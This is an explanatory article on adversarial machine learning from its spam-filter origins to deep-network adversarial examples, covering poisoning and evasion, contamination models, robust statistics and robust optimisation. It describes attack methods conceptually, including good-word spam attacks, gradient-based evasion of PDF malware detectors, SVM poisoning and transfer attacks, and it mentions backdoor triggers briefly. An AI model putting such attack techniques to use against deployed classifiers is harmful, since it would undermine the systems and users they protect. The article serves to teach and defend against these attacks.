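# The revival of adversarial machine learning after 2013, and the answers of high-dimensional robust statistics and robust optimisation

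## What it means to corrupt training data and test data

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models that learn from data, and of ways to build models that withstand them. The first work, in 2004, concerned spam filters, and the field grew large after 2013, when deep neural networks with excellent test scores turned out to be easy to fool. In a poisoning attack, an adversary corrupts the training data. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input to an already trained model so that the model errs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists attackers who change the source code or the model's parameters, and attackers who want to extract private information. Poisoning and evasion don't require access to the code or parameters, because they work entirely through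 the data.

### Learning from an average

A classifier is a rule that gives each input x a label y, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The parameters θ, a list of adjustable numbers, determine the rule, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the rule does on one example. Training usually means searching for the θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ). The designer's goal is to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss on a new example.

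The training average is a fair estimate of the risk if the training examples and the later inputs are independent draws from one probability distribution P. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) points out that this assumption has been useful for designing algorithms but implicitly excludes anyone who might change the distribution, during training or afterwards. The assumption often fails even when nobody intends harm. For example, a model trained on pictures from one camera may do poorly on pictures from another.

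A toy spam filter illustrates how an attacker can corrupt training data or test data. Suppose the filter gives each message a single score that rises with the number of suspicious words. The training set holds 100 legitimate messages with an average score of 2 and 100 spam messages with an average score of 8. For each class, the filter stores the mean score, which is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the scores in that class. It gives a new message the label of the class with the nearer mean, so the boundary lies at 5.

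To poison the filter, an adversary replaces ten typical legitimate messages with ten that score 42 and still carry the label "legitimate". The corruption fraction ε, the share of training points under the adversary's control, is 10 in 200, or 5 percent. The mean of the legitimate class rises from 2 to 6 and the boundary from 5 to 7, so all spam scoring between 5 and 7 gets through. Replacing a single typical message with one that scores 402 would have the same effect, because each point has a weight of only 1/100 in its class average but can lie any distance away. Kamath (2024) makes the general point in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that an adversary can make the error of the ordinary mean as large as they like by moving one sample far enough.

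Evasion does not change the training set, so the boundary stays at 5. A spammer whose message scores 5.6 rewords it until it scores 4.8. The filter works as well as before on everyone else's mail.

A poisoner may control only a few training points but can place them anywhere, while an evader may change every test input but only slightly. Backdoor attacks combine the two, since the attacker plants a behaviour by poisoning the training data and later sets it off with a chosen trigger in the input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

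### Three models of corrupted training data

A poisoner's power depends on ε, on whether the poisoner can remove good data as well as add bad data, and on whether the poisoner sees the sample before acting. Three standard contamination models differ on the last two points. A fair coin with ε = 0.1 is enough to show the differences.

The weakest of the three is the mixture that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. The data come from (1−ε)P + εN, where P is the clean distribution and N is any distribution the adversary chooses. The adversary may know P and the estimation method, but must choose N before the sample is drawn, and can add corrupted data but not remove clean data. The coin's apparent probability of heads can then be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55.

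In the next model, the adversary can replace P with any distribution Q within total variation distance ε of P. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. The adversary still does not see the sample, but can now take probability away from heads as well as add it to tails, so the range widens to between 0.4 and 0.6. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) calls the set of such distributions a "full neighbourhood" of P, and notes that other distances suit other faults, such as rounding errors.

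Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) base their survey, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, on the strong contamination model. In this model, the adversary inspects all n clean samples, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The remaining clean samples are called inliers, and the adversary's points are called outliers. Suppose ε = 0.1 and 100 tosses of a fair coin give 56 heads. An adversary who wants the coin to look biased towards heads can change ten tails to heads, which raises the total to 66 and adds to the excess that arose by chance. An adversary who had to choose the changes before seeing the tosses could not count on that excess.

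If an adversary reads the samples before choosing which to discard, the surviving inliers are no longer an independent sample from P, and any proof that relies on their independence fails. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) contrasts this with random discarding, which leaves a smaller but still independent sample. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) dates the total variation model to 1965 and the strong model to 2016, although learning theorists already knew a close relative of the strong model as "nasty noise".

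Seeing the sample helps the adversary less than one might expect, at least if data are plentiful. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that any method that works against an adversary who commits in advance can be converted into one that works against the corresponding adversary who sees the sample first. The converted method collects a much larger sample and runs the original method on a random part of it, which the adversary cannot predict. In the paper's general theorem, the size of this larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size and with the squared logarithm of the number of values to which the adversary may change a point.

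A learner sometimes does need more data against an adversary who sees the sample. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), as cited by Blanc and Valiant, shows that for testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution, n samples can suffice against an adversary who adds points without seeing the sample, while roughly n^(4/3) are necessary against one who sees it first. When there are infinitely many possible data values, the gap can be infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when the adversary adds points blindly, but cannot estimate with any amount of data when the adversary sees the sample. They concede that the family is somewhat contrived. For most practical purposes, then, keeping a training set secret is a weak defence against poisoning.

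### Small changes to a test input

The natural measure of an evasion attack is how far it moves the test input. The input is a vector of d numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and the adversary adds a perturbation δ to it. Two common measures of the size of δ are the ℓ2 norm, which is its ordinary length (the square root of δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number (max |δᵢ|). The perturbation set of radius ρ contains every δ whose norm is at most ρ.

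The choice of norm matters a lot in high dimensions. Suppose an image has 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and an adversary changes each by 0.01. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 but an ℓ2 norm of 1, because the 10,000 squared changes of 0.0001 add up to 1. With the same ℓ2 budget, the adversary could instead turn one black pixel white, which an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 would forbid.

The robust risk is the expected loss when the adversary replaces each test input with the worst one within radius ρ:

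R(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The expectation is over examples (x, y) from P, and the maximum is inside it, so the adversary, who knows the model, picks a separate δ for each example. When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary risk. In the mail filter, suppose 3 of 100 new spam messages score below 5 and 12 score below 6. The ordinary error on spam is 3 percent, but the robust error with ρ = 1 is 12 percent, because a spammer can get any message that scores below 6 under the boundary of 5.

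In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) focus on this quantity because if the loss is small for all perturbations in the set, no attack inside the set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A few hundred random test examples give a decent estimate of an average, but for a deep network researchers usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly and have to approximate it.

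The guarantee also covers only the perturbations in the specified set. A small ρ is meant to keep the true label fixed. If a stop sign is painted over to look like a yield sign, it is no longer a stop sign, and a classifier that labels it "yield" is correct. An attacker modifying malicious software can make large changes, as long as the program still runs and still does its harm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but defends it on the ground that a model that fails against these small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. A model that withstands the small perturbations may still fail against those attackers.

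### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the system: the architecture, the parameters, the training data and any defence. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing about these and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

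Even black-box attackers often know something about their target. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, observe that anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training set contained animals. The attacker can collect similar pictures, train a substitute model on them and use that model to design the attack.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Fresh random numbers for every prediction meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. Researchers study attackers with an unrealistic amount of information mainly because resistance to white-box attack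 implies resistance to black-box attack, but not the reverse. The contamination models make the same assumption, since even Huber's adversary may know the estimator and the clean distribution.

### Why plan for the worst case

Measuring only how a system copes with typical faults has little value against an opponent who adapts. Such an opponent studies the defence and then chooses the fault, as spammers have done for decades.

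Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures, so tolerance of random noise is weak evidence that a system will withstand an attack. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault, while an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. The gap is large in high dimensions because a random step moves an input only about 1/√d as far towards a flat boundary as a step of the same length aimed straight at it, where d is the number of dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that a linear classifier with d = 2,500 tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers, with bounds that depend on how sharply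 the boundary curves.

A guarantee against worst-case contamination must allow for some error that more data cannot remove. Suppose a coin is fair and Huber's adversary contaminates a tenth of the data with heads. Each recorded toss is then heads with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. The probability is also 0.55 if the coin lands heads 61.1 percent of the time and the adversary contaminates a tenth of the data with tails. No number of tosses can distinguish the two cases, so any estimator must be off by more than 5 percentage points in one of them. Diakonikolas and Kane give the same argument for the mean of a Gaussian, where the unavoidable error is of order ε in every dimension. Without contamination, the error would shrink towards zero as the sample grew.

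That verdict can be far too pessimistic when corruption is accidental, and a statistician who then assumes the strong model gives up achievable accuracy. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies outliers that scatter in the same way as the inliers but around the wrong centres, as readings from a badly calibrated instrument might. For Gaussian data, the error can then vanish with enough samples. In linear regression with outliers that do not depend on the clean data, the true coefficients can be recovered even when most observations are bad, although *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* shows that a fast algorithm may need more data.

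Methods designed to withstand an adversary can also help when there isn't one. Some distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that they occasionally produce extreme values without any tampering. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any adversarially robust method that uses no internal randomness also copes with such data. The sensible choice of contamination model depends on who can write to the dataset. If strangers can, as with text and images collected from the web, it is hard to avoid assuming an adversary.

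Poisoning belongs mainly to robust statistics, which deals with estimation from partly corrupted samples. Evasion belongs mainly to robust optimisation, which deals with decisions that must hold up against every value in an uncertainty set. Li's university course *Robustness in Machine Learning (CSE 599-M)* and Vepakomma's lecture notes *Robustness in train and test time* both divide the subject this way. The different budgets largely explain the division. When ε is small, most of the training set is still clean, and a statistician can use that majority to limit the influence of the rest. But a prediction concerns a single input, which the adversary may already have altered, and there is no clean majority to compare it with.

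## 1960 to 2012: robust statistics, robust optimisation and the first attacks on spam filters

Robust statistics and robust optimisation predate adversarial machine learning, and neither was developed to counter attackers. Statisticians began working on robust statistics around 1960 because real measurements contain gross errors. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan production and transport, started robust optimisation in 1973 because the figures they plan with are rarely exact. Research on attacks against spam filters followed in 2004, and the three fields developed largely separately until 2012.

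### Two bad readings in a thousand

If data are exactly Gaussian, the mean and the standard deviation are the most accurate summaries of their centre and spread. In 1960 John Tukey examined what happens when the data are only almost Gaussian. In Tukey's model, a fraction 1−ε of the observations come from a standard Gaussian, and a fraction ε from a Gaussian with the same centre but three times the standard deviation. Tukey compared the standard deviation with the mean absolute deviation, which averages the distances from the mean without squaring them. On purely Gaussian data, the mean absolute deviation has an efficiency of 88 percent, so it needs about an eighth more data for the same accuracy. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, reports that it overtakes the standard deviation at ε = 0.0018, or about two observations in a thousand. (Tukey's paper gave 0.018, which Peter Huber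 later corrected.)

Nobody would notice two such observations in a thousand by looking at the data. Others before Tukey, including the astronomer Arthur Eddington in 1914, had seen that the "optimal" formula can do worse than alternatives in practice. But Huber (2002) writes in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how badly some standard procedures react to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions.

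Throwing out the outliers and then using the ordinary formulas can fail. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, warns that outliers may be hard to recognise without a robust estimate to start from, and that several of them can mask one another. This happens in the poisoned spam filter from the previous section. Its ten planted messages, which score 42, raise the standard deviation of the "legitimate" class to a little over 12, so they lie just under three standard deviations from the class mean of 6. A rule that discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean would keep them all. Moving them further out makes no difference, because the standard deviation grows in proportion.

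In 1964, Huber proposed limiting each observation's pull on the estimate instead of deciding which observations to keep. The mean is the number T that minimises the sum of squared distances (xᵢ − T)², and the median minimises the sum of the plain distances |xᵢ − T|. Huber's loss combines the two. For a distance t, it equals t²/2 up to a cutoff k, and k|t| − k²/2 beyond it. An observation's pull is the slope of the loss, which grows without limit for the mean but stops at k for Huber's estimator. For ε = 0.1, the best cutoff is about 1.14 standard deviations, so a reading 1.14 standard deviations out has the same pull as one 1,000 out. Huber proved that this estimator has the smallest worst-case variance when the contamination is symmetric, but an adversary would rather put all the outliers on one side.

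### The breakdown point and the median

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the sample that someone must alter to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Huber gave the simple version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, put the breakdown point of the mean at 1/n, since one bad observation is enough, and that of the median at 1/2. (Loh counts the largest harmless fraction instead, which makes the mean's breakdown point 0.)

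The mean depends on how large every observation is, while the median depends almost entirely on their order. Suppose the toy filter had stored the median score of its 100 legitimate messages, which lies between the 50th and 51st lowest scores. An adversary who replaces ten messages can raise the median at most to a point between the 60th and 61st lowest of the original scores, however extreme the new scores are.

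An estimator that shifts with the data, so that adding 5 to every observation adds 5 to the estimate, cannot have a breakdown point above 1/2. Davies and Gather illustrate this with the readings 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and a copy of them shifted by a huge amount. Either half could be the genuine data, and any estimate is far from at least one of them. The condition on the estimator is necessary, because one that always returns 0 never breaks down. Huber thought it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 percent as to use uncritically a procedure that breaks down below 5 percent.

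The breakdown point only tells us when an estimate becomes worthless. For poisoning, the more useful quantity is how far a small ε can move it. Suppose the inliers come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sample is very large, and a fraction ε of it consists of outliers that all lie far to the right. The median b has half of all the data below it, and everything below it is an inlier. If Φ(b) denotes the share of the standard Gaussian below b, then

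(1 − ε) Φ(b) = 1/2, so b = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) ).

For small ε, the fraction 1/(2(1 − ε)) is about 1/2 + ε/2. The Gaussian density near its centre is about 0.4, so the median has to move by about (ε/2)/0.4, or 1.25ε, to cover the extra ε/2 of probability. This shift does not depend on how far away the outliers are, whereas the mean moves by ε times their distance.

An adversary in the strong contamination model can about double the shift by replacing the lowest inliers with outliers on the right. The condition is then Φ(b) − ε = 1/2, which gives a shift of about 2.5ε.

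| Corruption fraction ε | Shift when outliers are added on one side | Shift in the strong contamination model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The shifts are measured in standard deviations. A finite sample adds the usual random error, but Diakonikolas and Kane note that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to keep the total error proportional to ε.

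Huber showed in 1964 that, against added outliers, no estimator that moves with the data has a smaller worst-case shift than the median. The proof uses two contaminated distributions with the same shape, centred at b and −b, that can both arise from the same clean Gaussian centred at 0. Because the estimator moves with the data, its estimates for the two must differ by exactly 2b, so at least one is off by b or more. The median is less accurate than the mean on clean Gaussian data. Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, give its efficiency there as 2/π, so the median of 100 observations is about as accurate as the mean of 64. They consider this unacceptably low for some applications.

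### Constraints that hold for every value in a set

Operations researchers had a different problem, which was to choose a plan before they knew the exact prices, weights or demands that would apply to it. Stochastic programming is one approach, and it minimises the expected loss under a probability distribution for the unknown quantities. But Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that planners rarely know the distribution, and that the expectation can be very hard to compute when there are many unknowns. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed dropping the distribution and choosing the decision that does best against the worst values in an uncertainty set. Few people took up the idea until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui, Arkadi Nemirovski and others revived and extended it. Engineers had meanwhile developed similar methods for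 control systems that must stay stable when their parameters vary.

A loading problem shows how the method works. A truck can carry B kilograms, and the plan z lists how many crates of each type to load. If crates of type i weigh aᵢ, the plan must satisfy a·z ≤ B, where a·z is the sum of all the products aᵢzᵢ. When the weights are uncertain, the robust counterpart of this constraint requires a·z ≤ B for every weight vector a in the uncertainty set. That is an infinite number of constraints, but the plan satisfies all of them if it satisfies the worst one. Write each weight as its nominal value āᵢ plus an error uᵢ. If every error may be as large as s in either direction, the worst case for each term is an extra s|zᵢ|, and the robust counterpart is the single constraint

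ā·z + s Σ|zᵢ| ≤ B.

For 100 different crates, each nominally 50 kilograms with an error of up to 1 kilogram, the truck must be able to carry 5,100 kilograms instead of 5,000. This is very cautious, since it assumes that all 100 crates are overweight by the full kilogram. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski often used ellipsoids as the sets of allowed errors, which exclude such coincidences. The simplest ellipsoid is a ball, where the errors satisfy √(Σuᵢ²) ≤ s and the extra term is s times the ordinary length of z. With s = 3, a single crate may be 3 kilograms too heavy, but the truck needs only 30 kilograms of spare capacity, because the length of a vector of 100 ones is 10. In both cases the infinite family of constraints reduces to one convex constraint, which standard software can handle.

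In robust optimisation, every value in the uncertainty set counts equally, however improbable. Kuhn and colleagues note that this can make the resulting decisions too conservative for practical use.

### How much a perturbation can lower a margin

The same calculation gives the exact effect of the worst evasion attack on a linear classifier. Such a classifier computes w·x + b from an input x, with a list of weights w and a constant b, and predicts the label +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin of an example with true label y is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. After a perturbation δ, the margin is

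y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ.

The adversary wants the last term to be as negative as possible. If the ℓ∞ norm of δ can be at most ρ, each coordinate of δ can be anything between −ρ and ρ, independently of the others. The worst choice for coordinate i is a step of size ρ in the direction that lowers the margin, which reduces the margin by ρ|wᵢ|. Altogether the margin falls by ρ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ρ times the ℓ1 norm of w.

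For w = (2, −1, 0.5), ρ = 0.1 and an example with label +1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. If an example's margin exceeds 0.35, no perturbation within the radius can change its prediction. The inner maximum of the robust risk therefore has a simple formula for linear classifiers.

Each norm used to measure δ has a dual norm for measuring w, which gives the largest value of w·δ when δ has norm 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the margin in the example would fall by only 0.1 × √5.25, or about 0.23.

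In high dimensions, the ℓ1 norm of a classifier's weights can be much larger than their ℓ2 norm. A classifier with one weight of 1 has the same ℓ2 norm as one with 10,000 weights of 0.01, but an ℓ∞ perturbation with ρ = 0.01 can lower the margin of the first by 0.01 and that of the second by 1. Anyone working on robust optimisation in the 1990s could have used the formula, but it does not show how large the margins of real classifiers are.

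### Regularisation as protection against small disturbances

A support vector machine is a classifier that is linear in the inputs or in some transformation of them. Training minimises the sum of the hinge losses, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on the size of w. Practitioners used such penalties, known as regularisation, because they improved accuracy on new data, and the usual explanation was that a penalty keeps the classifier simple. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave a different one. Suppose an adversary may move the training inputs, as long as the distances add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, minimising the worst-case sum of hinge losses is exactly the same problem as minimising

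c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where ‖w‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the distances.

The proof relies on the classes overlapping, which means that every candidate classifier gets at least one training example wrong. The hinge loss of that example rises by exactly as much as its margin falls, so an adversary who uses the entire budget on that example adds c‖w‖* to the total. Spreading the budget over several examples can't add more, because no hinge loss rises faster than the margin falls. The standard support vector machine penalises the squared ℓ2 norm instead, which is equivalent once the penalty's weight is adjusted.

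The result is useful because the examples share a budget. If each of n examples could move by c, a robust method might need a penalty up to n times as large, which Xu and colleagues consider far too conservative. Some popular transformations always make the training data separable, and the penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst case.

Xu and colleagues mention spammers who change their messages as one reason to want a robust classifier, and they cite 2006 work by Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis on classifiers that withstand the deletion of features. The fields were otherwise generally separate. The equivalence concerns only training inputs that shift slightly and keep their labels, so it offers no protection against a poisoner who adds a mislabelled example far from where it belongs.

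### Spammers and their good words

Before there was a theory of such attacks, spammers were already misspelling words that filters associated with spam and adding words common in legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli name a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues as the first work in adversarial machine learning, followed in 2005 by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek's work on "good word" attacks, which add legitimate words to spam. Both works showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable.

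The arithmetic of a good-word attack resembles that of the margin, because many small effects add up. A linear filter sums the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. If a message is 3 points over the limit and each good word has a weight of −0.4, adding eight of them brings it under. Lowd and Meek were also among the first to study attackers who cannot look inside the classifier.

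In 2005 spammers began to put their text into images, where word-based filters could not read it. Defenders responded with databases of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much as websites do in CAPTCHA puzzles to block automated visitors, and defenders trained classifiers on the visual features of spam. Biggio and Roli conclude from this history that designers should simulate attacks before they deploy a system, because a designer who only reacts cannot stop a new attack.

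To simulate attacks systematically, designers first need a list of the possibilities. Marco Barreno and colleagues supplied one in 2006, in a paper that asked whether machine learning can be secure at all. Their taxonomy classifies attacks by three properties:

- **Influence.** A causative attack is what researchers now usually call poisoning, and an exploratory attack is what they usually call evasion.
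- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system without disturbing its normal operation. An availability attack makes the system useless for legitimate users, for example by causing a filter to block ordinary mail.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack is directed at particular inputs or users, and an indiscriminate attack at any of them.

In these terms, a good-word attack is an exploratory attack on integrity. Biggio and Roli use an extended version of this classification that also includes attacks on privacy and describes how much the attacker knows.

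### Poisoning a support vector machine with one example

Until 2012, researchers had studied poisoning mainly for simple anomaly detectors, which flag unusual data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) studied it for one of the most successful classifiers of the time. They assumed an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and who can add examples with any labels to the training set. They conceded that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but pointed out that an attacker could collect similar data instead.

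The attacker looks for the added example that most increases the retrained classifier's loss on a separate validation set. The search is difficult because each candidate changes the solution of the training problem. But that solution changes smoothly when the example moves slightly, so Biggio and colleagues could compute a direction that increases the loss and move the example that way in small steps. The method finds a good local maximum, which may not be the best one.

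They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, using three tasks: telling 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. Each linear classifier had 100 training examples, and the attacker had 500 validation examples. The test set contained about 2,000 images of each digit. Adding one example, or about 1 percent of the training set, raised the classification error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The attack optimised an ordinary image with the wrong label, and this image did considerably less damage before it was optimised. When they added several examples in a further experiment, the error rose steadily with the share of added examples in the training set, although it varied a lot from run to run.

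Biggio and colleagues chose the runs behind the single-example figures as illustrations. The training set had only 100 examples, which is few for images of 784 pixels, so a larger one would probably be harder to damage with one point. The attack also makes the strong assumption that the attacker controls the labels. A spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam. Even so, the regularisation penalty that Xu and colleagues had shown to protect against small shifts did not protect these classifiers from one carefully placed, mislabelled example.

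### What was missing in 2012

The best methods in robust statistics, which looked like the natural defence against this kind of poisoning, were impractical for data with hundreds of dimensions. Tukey had proposed a median for multivariate data, defined as a point that is central from every direction at once. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives the furthest this median can shift when a fraction ε of the data is contaminated. For Gaussian data in two or more dimensions, the limit is Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))). At ε = 0.1 this is 0.28 standard deviations, about double the figure for one dimension, and it does not grow beyond two dimensions.

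But computing Tukey's median is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for high dimensions is very unlikely to exist. Diakonikolas and Kane report similar hardness results for essentially all the classical robust estimators. They also describe a method that combines one-dimensional medians from many directions. Its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, but its running time grows with 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a 784-pixel digit, 2^d is about 10^236. Simpler medians are fast, but their error grows with the dimension. Nobody had an estimator of a high-dimensional mean that was both fast and accurate when a fixed share of the data was bad.

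Evasion research had a different gap, in that its attacks were mostly tested on spam filters and other fairly simple classifiers. It was easy to assume that better models would be harder to fool. Computer security researchers had held workshops on the subject since 2007, but most people who built image and speech recognisers had no particular reason to follow them. A gradient-based evasion attack appeared in 2013, and evidence that deep networks could be fooled too came soon afterwards.

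## 2013 to 2018: why research on attacks against machine learning revived

Research on attacks against machine learning was a small branch of computer security in 2012 and a large field by 2018. Over the same period, classifiers with near-human test scores proved easy to fool, attacks came to require little computation, and some attacks worked on commercial services and physical objects. Companies also let models learn from data that strangers supplied, and new theory raised hopes of provable defences. The evidence that these developments drew people into the field is much stronger for some than for others.

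### Accurate classifiers that were easy to fool

In a 2018 lecture titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Somesh Jha said that machine learning reached "human-level performance" around 2013 on many tasks, including recognising objects and faces, reading addresses and solving CAPTCHAs. Jha added that people are not very good at some parts of these tests, and that the test data were not very diverse.

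Some evidence also suggested that complicated classifiers resist evasion. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a nonlinear support vector machine. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025 percent of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that nonlinear ones resist evasion.

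*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) presented an attack on nonlinear classifiers. Such a classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for files that it treats as malicious. The gradient of g gives the rate at which the score changes with each input number, so an attacker who can compute it knows which changes affect the score most. The attack lowers g(x) in small steps while keeping the file within a set distance of the original. It continues past the boundary where g(x) is zero, because a defender could catch a file that had only just crossed it by moving the threshold slightly.

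The test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, half of them for training. The classifiers counted occurrences of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal can corrupt a file. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 0.5 percent of harmless files. An attacker with full knowledge of the model got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine by adding five to ten keywords. Evading a nonlinear one took somewhat more added keywords.

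Neural networks with one hidden layer resisted the plain attack much better, but largely because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, which left the search with no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it evaded the networks far more often. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, these were the first results to show that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion.

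Those networks were small and took keyword counts as input. That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a similar weakness in deep networks for image recognition. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team wanted to see what networks had learned, not to study security, and expected that only a visible change to the object or its background would change a network's classification.

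For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where f(x) is the network's label for x. Solving this exactly is hard. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weight until the network answered l. The standard routine they used, L-BFGS, computes the gradient many times for each image. Goodfellow (2018), a co-author, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper.

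The method worked on every image tested, in all the networks studied, including AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. For 64 images, the root mean square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and people could hardly see the difference. One figure shows altered photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

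Experiments on the handwritten digits of MNIST compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. A network with two hidden layers misclassified 1.6 percent of the test digits, but adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times as large, left digits barely readable, yet a classifier still got 51 percent of them right.

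Szegedy and colleagues also calculated, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper bound on how much it can magnify the difference between two inputs. Multiplying the eight bounds gives an upper bound of roughly 800,000 for the whole network. The true factor may be much smaller, so this bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough bound would have ruled them out.

### Transfer between networks

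If altered images fooled only the network they were made for, the problem would be limited, because an attacker would need access to that network to make them. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such images also fooled other networks by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. The researchers altered the test images just enough for A to get all of them wrong, then gave the same images to B and C. They also tried larger versions of the same perturbations.

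| Change to the test images | Average distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fools A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

On unaltered images, all three networks had an error of about 2 percent. The smallest perturbations therefore raised C's error only slightly, while the enlarged ones caused about 16 times as many errors as noise of the same size. In a separate experiment with six models, some of them linear, the share of adversarial examples made for one model that also fooled another ranged from 2 to 87 percent.

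Biggio and colleagues had already found in their PDF experiment that attacks could transfer between models. They simulated an attacker who could not inspect the detector but had 100 files from outside its training set. The attacker trained a substitute of the same type on these files, using the detector's outputs as labels, and designed the attack against the substitute. The attack succeeded only slightly less often than one designed with full knowledge of the detector. Training the substitute on the files' true labels worked about as well.

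### A one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with a single step. If a perturbation is small, the loss changes almost linearly:

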